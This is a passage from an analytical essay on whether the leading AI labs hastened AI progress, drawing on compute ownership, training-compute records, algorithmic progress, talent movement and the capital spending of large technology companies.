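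These counts show that many organisations can build good models, but they are weak evidence about which organisations were needed for AI to advance as fast as it did. GPT-3 and a later model that copied it each count as one model. A company that releases frequent updates also gets a higher count than one that releases a single larger model.

### Who owns the computing capacity

The companies with the most chips are mostly not the safety-motivated labs. Five American hyperscalers, or companies that run very large data centres, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The five are Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, which alone owned about a quarter of the world's capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch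 AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity the largest developers were using in December 2025, in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Developer | Best estimate | 90 per cent range |
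|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

These five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest went to smaller developers, other cloud customers and uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Developers outside the labs therefore had more than enough chips in 2025 to train a frontier model.

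But some of those chips would not exist without the labs. OpenAI's own use grew about seventeenfold in the two years to December 2025, and Epoch AI credits ChatGPT with setting off the investment boom. Chip ownership in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what outside developers could have done without OpenAI. The years before ChatGPT are more informative, because companies had bought their chips for other reasons.

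### Removing the three labs from the record

A simple exercise is to list the language models that set a new record for training compute, remove the three labs' models, and measure how long other developers took to reach the same level. The table uses the formula of six operations per parameter per token where both counts are known, with an adjustment for T5, which uses only about half its parameters on each token. The figure for Meena is calculated from the chips used and the training time. The figures for GPT-2, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Grok 3 are rough estimates.

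| Date | Record-holder | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | OpenAI | under 10²⁰ |
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 2 × 10²¹ |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | Facebook | 4 × 10²¹ |
| September 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8 × 10²¹ |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 3 × 10²² |
| January 2020 | Meena | Google | 1.0 to 1.6 × 10²³ |
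| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 9 × 10²³ |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra | Google DeepMind | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 | xAI | 5 × 10²⁶ |

The list stops in early 2025 because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish enough about their largest models.

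Outside developers passed the training compute of GPT-1 in four months and GPT-2 in five, but took much longer to match GPT-3. The Israeli start-up AI21 Labs did so with Jurassic-1 in August 2021, after 14 months. Microsoft and Nvidia clearly passed GPT-3 with Megatron-Turing NLG, which they announced that October, three months before publishing the full paper. Google's PaLM came 22 months after GPT-3 and used eight times as much compute. Google may have matched GPT-3 sooner, because the version of LaMDA it described in January 2022 used about as much compute as GPT-3, and Google had first demonstrated LaMDA in May 2021.

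GPT-3 had about ten times as many parameters as the largest dense model before it, but only two to three times as much training compute as Meena, a fairly small chatbot that Google had trained over and over on the same text. So four months before GPT-3, a developer outside the three labs was already willing to put a comparable amount of compute into one language model, though it used that compute differently.

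The training compute record outside the three labs grew several hundredfold in the 15 months from BERT to Meena. At anything like that rate, it would have passed GPT-3 within a few months. Instead, it hardly moved for a year or more, even though OpenAI had published how it built GPT-3. The early growth probably came from using more of the chips that companies already had, which could not continue for long. The estimated delay without GPT-3 of eight months to a year, which is based on the growth of outside models, therefore looks too short.

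How long an outside developer took to match GPT-4's training compute depends on whether Gemini Ultra is credited to Google or to DeepMind. If it is Google's model, an outside developer passed GPT-4 after nine months, in December 2023. If it is DeepMind's, the first clear match was the largest Llama 3.1 model in July 2024, after 16 months. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Removing DeepMind does not change the table before December 2023, because its earlier language models, Gopher and Chinchilla, never held the record.

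Without DeepMind, Google would probably have fallen between these two dates. In May 2023 it released PaLM 2, which had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, according to internal documents obtained by CNBC. Those figures imply about a third of GPT-4's estimated training compute. PaLM 2 came out only two months after GPT-4, so Google must have planned most of the training before seeing the finished GPT-4.

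The uncertainty about GPT-4's training compute could also change the result. If OpenAI used only half as much as Epoch AI estimates, Inflection AI matched it eight months later, in November 2023, with a model that the company said took about 10²⁵ FLOP. But Inflection's founders included Mustafa Suleyman, who had also co-founded DeepMind, and Musk started xAI, which took the record in 2025, after falling out with OpenAI. A scenario that strictly excludes the three labs might therefore have to exclude both companies as well.

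Without the labs, the delays would probably have been at least as long as these lags, because the followers had seen the leader succeed. AI21 gave Jurassic-1 178 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, almost exactly the same as GPT-3, so it did not have to find out for itself whether a model of that size was worth building. On the other hand, outside developers could have hired the labs' staff and rented their chips, which would have shortened the delay. They could also have matched GPT-4's abilities without matching its compute. DeepSeek-V3 was better than the original GPT-4 but used only about a sixth of its estimated compute.

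### Compute and better methods

DeepSeek could do this partly because methods had improved in the 21 months since GPT-4. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and measure it by how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. It includes better training data as well as better algorithms.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At this rate, a developer needs about a third as much compute after one year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this estimate with a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which implies a halving time of 6 months, and a separate study of open models, which implies 7½ months.

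Ho and colleagues concluded that extra compute had contributed more to progress than better methods. A rough calculation gives the same answer for recent years. Epoch AI estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows by a factor of four to five each year. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months, each operation is worth 2.8 times as much after a year. The two effects multiply, so on a logarithmic scale compute accounts for about three-fifths of the combined growth.

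This calculation assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large models. Ho and colleagues had looked for differences and found them negligible. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested the assumption by training small models with and without the main inventions of the period. The earlier estimate implied an efficiency gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, but the small-scale experiments accounted for a gain of less than 100 times. The paper then compared transformers with the older recurrent networks at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Allowing for this, it could explain a gain of about 7,000 times, most of it from the switch to transformers.

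If Gundlach and colleagues are right, credit for methods is hard to separate from credit for compute. Google invented the transformer, but much of its benefit appeared only in very large models. Gundlach and colleagues add that such inventions may look modest in small experiments, so a developer may have to spend heavily to learn how much one helps. This strengthens the case that OpenAI made a difference with GPT-3, since by paying for a much larger model first, it also showed what existing methods could do. It also means that a hyperscaler with many chips would have gained more from the same published methods than a university could.

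*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and expresses it with two simple models. In the usual one, capability is C = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Doubling either doubles capability. An extreme alternative is

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) means the smaller of the two. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100, and better algorithms do not raise it at all. Raising T to 100 multiplies capability by a hundred, because the developer can finally make full use of the algorithms it already has.

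The same paper offers another explanation for the finding, which is that researchers developed methods suited to large models because companies kept building larger models. If nobody had built GPT-3, researchers might have put more effort into methods that work well at small scale. Progress would then have slowed less than the experiments suggest, because Gundlach and colleagues could test only the methods that researchers had actually developed.

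Followers may also benefit from better methods faster than leaders do. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a LessWrong post, estimates how fast the compute needed to repeat an old result falls, rather than the compute needed to reach a new one. A commenter calculated that some of the post's data implied a 16- to 26-fold fall per year and thought even this might be slightly high. Part of any such fall depends on leaders, because followers can distill the leaders' models and know which methods worked.

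### OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

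In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The pretraining loss, which OpenAI measured on its own computer code, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and about 17 per cent a year in the second.

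Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which may distort the comparison, and that it tested the models on only a small amount of text. Raschka would have liked a plot of loss against training compute. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

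If the acceleration is real, its cause matters for how much the field depends on a leader. AI models might be helping to design their successors, in which case the company with the best models could pull further ahead and would be harder to replace. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then, in about March 2026, finished a model that combined two years of research. On this view, OpenAI was making up for lost time, and the jump is not evidence of a lasting advantage.

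Before the jump, OpenAI's pretraining loss had barely changed for almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, so Meta and DeepSeek had a nearly fixed pretraining target to match. OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning for reasoning. The months Meta took to match GPT-4's compute may therefore understate how long it would need to match a leader whose pretraining was improving quickly.

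Comparable figures from a developer outside the three labs would show whether the acceleration is general. So far the only other company to publish its loss over time is Anthropic, which released its curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic's loss has also fallen, but its curve cannot show what Google or Alibaba would have done without the three labs, because Anthropic is one of them.

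Test scores suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic, though closely related, did not speed up at the same time. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist compares their progress on an index that combines many tests. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not double until late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both changes and that Anthropic adopted it later. DeepSeek had matched OpenAI's o1 within about four months, so a follower can copy a particular model quickly and still take a year or more to reach the leader's rate of progress.

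## Whether frontier researchers could have been replaced

Several developers outside the three labs had enough chips for a frontier model, and anyone could read how OpenAI had built GPT-3, so the scarce input may have been people. On one view, the field would have moved much more slowly without a few dozen researchers who had rare skill or a rare conviction that AGI was within reach. On the other, so many people worked in machine learning that others would have taken their place.

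No one can observe how AI would have developed without Ilya Sutskever, but economists have measured what happened in other sciences after leading researchers suddenly died or were dismissed.

### Deaths and dismissals in other sciences

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still doing research. On average, they died at 57 and had 47 coauthors each. The economists compared the surviving coauthors with similar scientists whose own eminent coauthor had lived, to control for ageing and general trends in publishing. After a death, the coauthors' output, weighted by journal standing, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and never recovered. The decline took three or four years to become clear, perhaps because the star's last ideas and grants kept the work going for a while.

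The stars seem to have mattered to their coauthors mainly as a source of ideas, rather than of money and favours. Coauthors who worked on the topics most similar to the star's lost about 12 per cent, while those whose star had close ties to the main funding agency lost no more than others. Even so, an overall loss of 5 to 8 per cent is small for someone who is supposed to be irreplaceable, although it leaves out work that the star would have done without these coauthors.

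A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), followed 3,076 small research fields in which 452 eminent life scientists had been active before they died. Compared with similar fields that had not lost an eminent scientist, the dead scientist's former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers and everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Collaborators had written only about a tenth of the papers, so total output rose by about 5 per cent, though this estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change. Many of the new papers came from scientists in other fields, and the new papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still alive.

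If AI worked the same way as the life sciences, other people would have filled the gap left by the labs, but perhaps with a different kind of AI. A field can be just as productive without its leader and still take years longer to reach the particular result the leader was after. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their findings to fields such as particle physics, where equipment costs so much that a few large teams do all the work. In 2017 AI's equipment needs were fairly close to those of the life sciences, and Google trained the original transformer on eight graphics processors. By the time of GPT-4, an outsider with a good idea would also have needed expensive equipment to take the labs' place.

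The dismissals in Nazi Germany were a much larger shock. From 1933 the government removed Jewish and politically opposed scientists from the universities. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger (2012) traced German and Austrian departments of physics, chemistry and mathematics from 1926 to 1980. The losses were uneven, and Heidelberg, for example, lost 60 per cent of its mathematicians but none of its physicists. Allied bombs later destroyed some departments' buildings, so Waldinger could compare the loss of people with the loss of buildings and equipment.

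Losing 10 per cent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.21 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for losing 10 per cent of its buildings. The bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but those that lost scientists still had not in 1980. Waldinger estimates that the dismissals reduced the affected departments' output by a third, or 9,576 papers in leading journals. The dismissed scientists' own papers account for only 1,181 of these.

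Recruitment explains much of the rest. Losing a scientist in the top 5 per cent lowered a department's long-run output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, while losing any scientist lowered it by 0.2. The published version of *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) attributes this to stars attracting other successful scientists. *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) found that scientists who kept their posts did not become less productive when their department lost good colleagues, unless they had recently written papers with a dismissed scientist. An earlier draft (Waldinger, 2009) puts the fall in these co-authors' productivity at about 13 per cent in physics and 16.5 per cent in chemistry.

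Most of the scientists dismissed from German departments found posts abroad, so other countries often gained the researchers Germany lost. *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention*, by Moser, Voena and Waldinger, compares the fields of chemists who fled to the United States with those of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields, mainly because the émigrés drew new researchers into them. The damage to one department therefore overstates the damage to science. The same caution applies to AI, because the labs' researchers could have worked elsewhere if the labs had never existed.

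### The transformer's inventors and OpenAI's early leaders

"Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, had eight authors, and all of them had left Google by March 2024. VentureBeat listed their new jobs when seven of them met at an Nvidia conference that month. Noam Shazeer was running the chatbot company Character, and Aidan Gomez was running Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar had founded Essential AI, and Llion Jones had co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo. Illia Polosukhin was working on blockchains and Jakob Uszkoreit on designing medicines. Only Łukasz Kaiser had joined a safety-motivated lab, moving to OpenAI in 2021, a year after GPT-3.

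OpenAI built its first three GPT models without any of the transformer's inventors, and Google presented Gemini in December 2023, after all of them had left the company. Once Google had published the design, other capable people could use it, so keeping the inventors was not essential. These examples are weak evidence of who else would have invented the transformer, and the record of parallel invention is a better guide to that.

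Sutskever and Dario Amodei had both worked at Google before they joined OpenAI. As a student in Toronto, Sutskever helped build AlexNet, the network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and convinced much of the field that large neural networks worked. In 2013 Google bought the company he had formed with his supervisor Geoffrey Hinton and another student. He then worked on translation at Google Brain until he left to help found OpenAI. Amodei trained as a physicist and started in AI in 2014, working on speech recognition at Baidu's laboratory in California. He spent less than a year at Google Brain before moving to OpenAI in 2016.

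Neither built anything like GPT-3 at Google, but they left before the transformer existed, so this does not show that Google would have held them back. Amodei's departure from OpenAI is a better test of how easily a leading team can be replaced. He and several colleagues who had worked on GPT-3 left around the end of 2020, yet OpenAI released ChatGPT two years later and GPT-4 a few months after that. OpenAI could clearly manage without them, though it might have moved faster had they stayed. But their successors inherited a working model, a rich backer and a clear plan, and the people who first chose that plan may have been harder to replace.

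Google in effect paid $2.7 billion to rehire one researcher, Noam Shazeer. He joined the company in 2000 and left in 2021, after it refused to release his chatbot. In 2024 Google brought him back through a technology licensing deal worth that amount and made him a co-leader of Gemini, according to Huxiu's *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人* (2026). Two years later he left for OpenAI to lead research on model design. Altman wrote that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI began and that it "only took 10 years", according to Moyo's *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (2026).

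The $2.7 billion also paid for Character's technology, and it reflects Shazeer's value to Google rather than how much he speeds up the field. When several companies are nearly level, a lead of a few months can be worth billions. A researcher who moves between them may decide which company wins but hardly change when AGI arrives.

### Movement between the labs

SignalFire (2025), which maintains a database of more than 650 million professionals, found that Anthropic was gaining engineers from its rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI, and that for DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. Anthropic had kept 80 per cent of the people it had hired over the previous two years, DeepMind 78 per cent and OpenAI 67 per cent. SignalFire is a venture capital firm, so it has an interest in how attractive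 start-ups look to skilled workers. Fast growth also raises this measure of retention, because many new employees have had little time to leave.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to follow 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 of them for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio of hires to departures was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

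These moves suggest that the skills are useful to many employers, including ones outside the three labs. But companies would not compete so hard for the same people if equally good ones were easy to find. Stars also bring others with them, as they did in the departments Waldinger studied. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold, moved to Anthropic in June 2026, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. Jeff Dean left Google that August with three other well-known researchers to found a start-up.

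The supply of researchers below the very top seems to have grown quickly. Zeki estimates that OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97 per cent a year and Anthropic's by 152 per cent. After four years at those rates, OpenAI's staff would be about 15 times as large and Anthropic's about 40 times. Most of the people now doing the labs' research must therefore have joined after the labs became famous and rich. The data begin in 2022, too late to show how many people could have done the early work on GPT-2 and GPT-3.

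### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

DeepSeek provides evidence from outside this circle. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) uses a public research catalogue to study the people who wrote the company's first five papers. Careers could be traced for 201 of them, of whom 111 had studied and worked only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had spent time at an American institution, 31 of them for just one year.

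In June 2026 the Hoover Institution extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 per cent) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions, almost the same proportion as before. So had ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers. The 80 authors with some American experience were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each, so training abroad may still have mattered more than their number suggests.

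DeepSeek's authors were not novices either. In the first study, their median citation count was 249, against 338 for people credited on OpenAI's o1 safety report. Among the 31 who had worked on every DeepSeek paper, the median was 501. These comparisons are rough because DeepSeek credits many people who are not researchers. About a quarter of those listed on the V3 paper labelled data or handled business and compliance. The catalogue's records may also mix up people who share a name, since they place some DeepSeek authors at a children's hospital and a drug company.

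Even with these errors, the studies make it hard to argue that only a few dozen people in San Francisco and London had the skill to build frontier models in 2025. They are weaker evidence about 2019, because DeepSeek's researchers could learn from later published work on GPT-3, Chinchilla and Llama. In that sense, the Western labs had helped train even those who had never left China.

### Conviction as the scarce input

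Some people who want the three labs to shut down think the rest of the field lacked the conviction that very large models were worth building, more than the skill to build them. They point out that the labs' founders took AGI seriously in the 2010s, when earlier disappointments had made the subject nearly taboo and investors had little interest in it. They argue that purely commercial companies would have had better uses for their money. On this view, people who believed in AGI were still driving progress after language models became popular, and no other large organisation had a serious plan for reaching it. If the labs had closed, the argument goes, other companies would have kept enlarging language models but might have taken decades longer to reach AGI.

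The early record fits the first part of this argument well. Baidu had a scaling law in 2017, Google had the chips, and Microsoft and Nvidia had the software, but OpenAI built GPT-3. If skill or equipment had been the main constraint, one of the others should have built such a model first.

The claim that nobody else would pursue AGI has held up much less well. Zuckerberg decided that Meta had to "solve general intelligence", and both Meta and Microsoft now have superintelligence groups that compete with DeepMind for staff. Neither company started out believing in AGI, but commercial rivalry was enough to make them pursue it once they had seen what language models could do. Closing the three labs today would therefore be unlikely to end the pursuit of AGI.

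These later arrivals cannot show what would have happened if the labs had never existed, because they had the labs' example to follow and were often founded or staffed by people from them. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman built Microsoft's group, and Meta recruited heavily from OpenAI for its own. Musk had co-founded OpenAI before he started xAI. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng is the most likely to have reached his conviction independently, but even he credited GPT-3 with making the direction clear. Conviction may have spread between 2018, when it was scarce, and 2024 because the labs' success persuaded people.

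Expecting AGI to be dangerous does not help anyone build it. Sutskever's useful belief was that neural networks would keep improving with enough computing power, and others could hold it without sharing his worries, as Liang did. Shazeer was enthusiastic about large language models at Google long before ChatGPT, but he could not commit the company's chips or release its products. People with this belief therefore worked outside the three labs too, but the labs were unusual because such people ran them and decided how to spend the money.

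A few such people at the top may be enough. A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that anyone who joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab" and was then suddenly asked to build products for Google. Many of the people who did the work, then, had come for interesting research and would presumably have done it for another employer.

### The same people at other employers

Without the three labs, most of their researchers would have worked at Google, Meta or a university. The labs' contribution through these researchers is the difference between what the researchers did together, with a large budget and a common aim, and what they would have done apart.

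Working together matters a great deal when progress requires a single experiment that needs a lot of compute. Suppose fifty researchers share a computing cluster equally, and each trains a separate model. If they pool their shares, they can train one model with fifty times the compute. Under OpenAI's 2020 rule for allocating compute, that model should be about 18 times as large as each separate one. Researchers training fifty small models would not have discovered what GPT-3 could do, however talented they were.

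David Luan, who moved from OpenAI to Google, said that Google's system of chip credits made it difficult to pool chips. His case suggests that moving OpenAI's people to Google would not have been enough to reproduce OpenAI's results. But Luan was only one person, and OpenAI had drawn some of the strongest advocates of large models away from Google, the company with the most chips. If Sutskever, Amodei and the others had all been at Google when the transformer appeared, they might have persuaded its leaders to change the system.

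Talent and money do not guarantee a stable team. Thinking Machines, a well-funded start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, lost four of its co-founders within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). One of them, Lilian Weng, returned to OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve its successors. Shazeer also went back to Google, even though he had his own company. Starting a lab that can stay at the frontier seems harder than recruiting people who could work there.

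The labs' researchers therefore look easier to replace one at a time than as teams. Without those teams, the early work on very large models could have come a year or more later, even if every member had stayed in AI. The delay would have been much shorter if Google or another rich company had given the same people one large budget.

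## Whether large technology companies would have invested anyway

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could all have afforded to develop frontier models. They were spending tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres and other assets well before ChatGPT, and defenders of the labs argue that some of this money would soon have gone into frontier models anyway. Critics reply that the companies spent it on cloud services, advertising and video until OpenAI gave them a reason to change.

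### Capital spending from 2015 to 2026

Capital spending is money spent on lasting assets such as buildings, servers and chips. The table shows what the four companies paid in cash for property and equipment, in billions of dollars. The figures come from their filings, with Microsoft's quarters regrouped into calendar years. Finboard's *Alphabet Inc* gives the same figures for Google's parent company, and Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, gives totals within about 2 per cent of these for 2015, 2020 and 2024. The last row shows the companies' plans as of October 2026, as reported in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) and *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

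| Year | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 24 |
| 2016 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 31 |
| 2017 | 13 | 12 | 7 | 9 | 41 |
| 2018 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 14 | 67 |
| 2019 | 24 | 17 | 15 | 14 | 69 |
| 2020 | 22 | 40 | 15 | 18 | 95 |
| 2021 | 25 | 61 | 19 | 23 | 127 |
| 2022 | 31 | 64 | 31 | 25 | 151 |
| 2023 | 32 | 53 | 27 | 35 | 147 |
| 2024 | 53 | 83 | 37 | 56 | 228 |
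| 2025 | 91 | 132 | 70 | 83 | 376 |
| 2026 (planned) | 195–205 | 220 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |

The companies also acquire servers through finance leases, which are much like buying on credit. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* includes these leases and puts the total at $251 billion for 2024 and $416 billion for 2025. Other counts for 2025 come to about $410 billion. The plans for 2026 also include some leases. According to Fitzgerald, the four companies spent over $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

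Large technology companies' capital spending totals include much more than AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses and delivery vans, and its cloud business accounted for less than half of the total over the past ten years. S&P Global Ratings (2018) noted that Alphabet's spending almost tripled in early 2018 partly because it paid $2.4 billion for a building in New York. The companies do not publish the share that goes to AI.

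### Extending the earlier trend

Between 2015 and 2022, the total grew by about 30 per cent a year. If it had kept growing at that rate, spending in year t would have been

151 × 1.304^(t − 2022)

in billions of dollars. This gives $197 billion for 2023, $257 billion for 2024 and $335 billion for 2025. The companies actually spent less than this in 2023 and 2024, and somewhat more in 2025. Over the three years together, they spent about $750 billion, against nearly $790 billion on the trend. By this measure, the AI boom did not push spending clearly above its old path until 2026.

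The result depends heavily on the growth rate, however.

| Growth per year after 2022 | 2025 ($ billion) | 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent, as from 2015 to 2022 | 335 | 436 |
| 23 per cent, as from 2018 to 2022 | 279 | 342 |
| 10 per cent, an assumed slowdown | 201 | 221 |
| Actual or planned | 376 | 720–740 |

The gap for 2026 is therefore about $300 billion to $500 billion, less perhaps $40 billion for leases. The highest trend is probably too high, because it includes Amazon's spending during the pandemic. Amazon more than tripled its capital spending between 2019 and 2021, as people stayed at home and shopped online, while Alphabet's fell in 2020 for the second year running, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2021). The three companies other than Amazon increased their spending by 24 per cent a year from 2015 to 2022. At that rate they would have spent $168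 billion in 2025, but they spent $244 billion.

Very low interest rates also helped investment in the early years. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2017) gave the "zero interest rate world" as one reason for cloud companies to lease their equipment. Rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, which should have slowed investment, so cheap borrowing cannot explain the later jump. But the companies had less need to borrow than usual. In 2021, the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, held 3.3 times as much cash as they spent on capital investment, according to S&P Global (2026). That was three times the ratio at the peak of the dot-com boom, and companies have since used some of this cash for the AI build-out. The labs did not create that cash, and without it the boom would have been smaller or started later.

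Demand for cloud computing was also growing. In 2018 about 20 of the world's largest cloud and internet companies raised their capital spending by 43 per cent to almost $120 billion, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported by Mission Critical. Some of that growth would have continued without language models. Amazon now says that customers who invest in AI also buy more of its ordinary cloud services, so the two kinds of demand can't be cleanly separated. Better chips also made AI a better investment, and chip designers had customers in video games and recommendation systems long before ChatGPT. Alphabet also needed to catch up on routine replacement of old equipment, which it had put off for several years.

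None of these causes explains why the jump was so concentrated in a few companies. Interest rates affect every company, but Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle went from 13 per cent of all S&P 500 capital spending in 2020 to 30 per cent in 2025, and analysts expect them to reach 52 per cent by 2028. AI is the obvious explanation, but this does not settle whether AI would have become so attractive without the labs.

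In 2023, Amazon and Meta cut their capital spending and Alphabet's barely rose, so the three together spent 11 per cent less than in 2022. This is the best evidence of where spending was heading. Amazon's cloud business also spent less, so the fall was not only due to warehouses. Microsoft, the one company with a large stake in OpenAI, spent 45 per cent more, including leases. The other three raised their spending in 2024. Data centres take a long time to plan and build, and Platformonomics notes that even Google needed more than a year after ChatGPT to speed up. The earlier growth in spending had apparently ended before the AI boom got going, although one year of lower spending after a pandemic does not show what the companies would have spent by 2026.

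Epoch AI estimates that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle grew by 72 per cent a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. The research firm CreditSights, cited by Silicon Canals, estimated that about 75 per cent of 2026 spending would go to AI. That leaves roughly $180 billion for everything else, only about a fifth more than the companies' total spending in 2022. This suggests that without AI, their spending might have grown by about 5 per cent a year. They would still have spent something on AI, since Meta would have bought chips to recommend videos and Google would have used language models in Search.

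### Microsoft's reason for backing OpenAI

In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its co-founder Bill Gates about a proposed investment in OpenAI. The email became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Confino (2024) describes it as part of the exchange that would "ultimately kick-start" Microsoft's investment in AI.

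In *Thoughts on OpenAI*, Scott (2019) admitted that he had been dismissive when OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were competing to produce "the most impressive game-playing stunt". He changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. Google had published the design of its BERT model, but Microsoft still needed about six months to train its own version because Microsoft's computing systems were not good enough. Google had already had the model for at least six months, so it had a year to use BERT and move on to something larger.

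This was also hurting Microsoft's products. Models like BERT had just added 10 percentage points to one measure of how well Google Search answered questions, and Scott found Gmail's suggestions for finishing a sentence "scarily good". He wrote that Microsoft had very good researchers, but its core deep-learning teams were small and their ambitions had been limited. Even with more money, they would need time to learn. He thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML [machine learning] scale". Nadella replied the same day that the email explained why he wanted "to do this", and copied in the chief financial officer. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the following month.

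The email is strong evidence that Microsoft would have had a motive to spend more on AI even without OpenAI, because the rival that worried Scott most was Google. He wrote it more than three years before ChatGPT was released, when he had no reason to justify himself to the public. Microsoft also made progress by itself. Eight months after the email, it presented Turing-NLG, which was about fifty times as large as the version of BERT it had struggled with.

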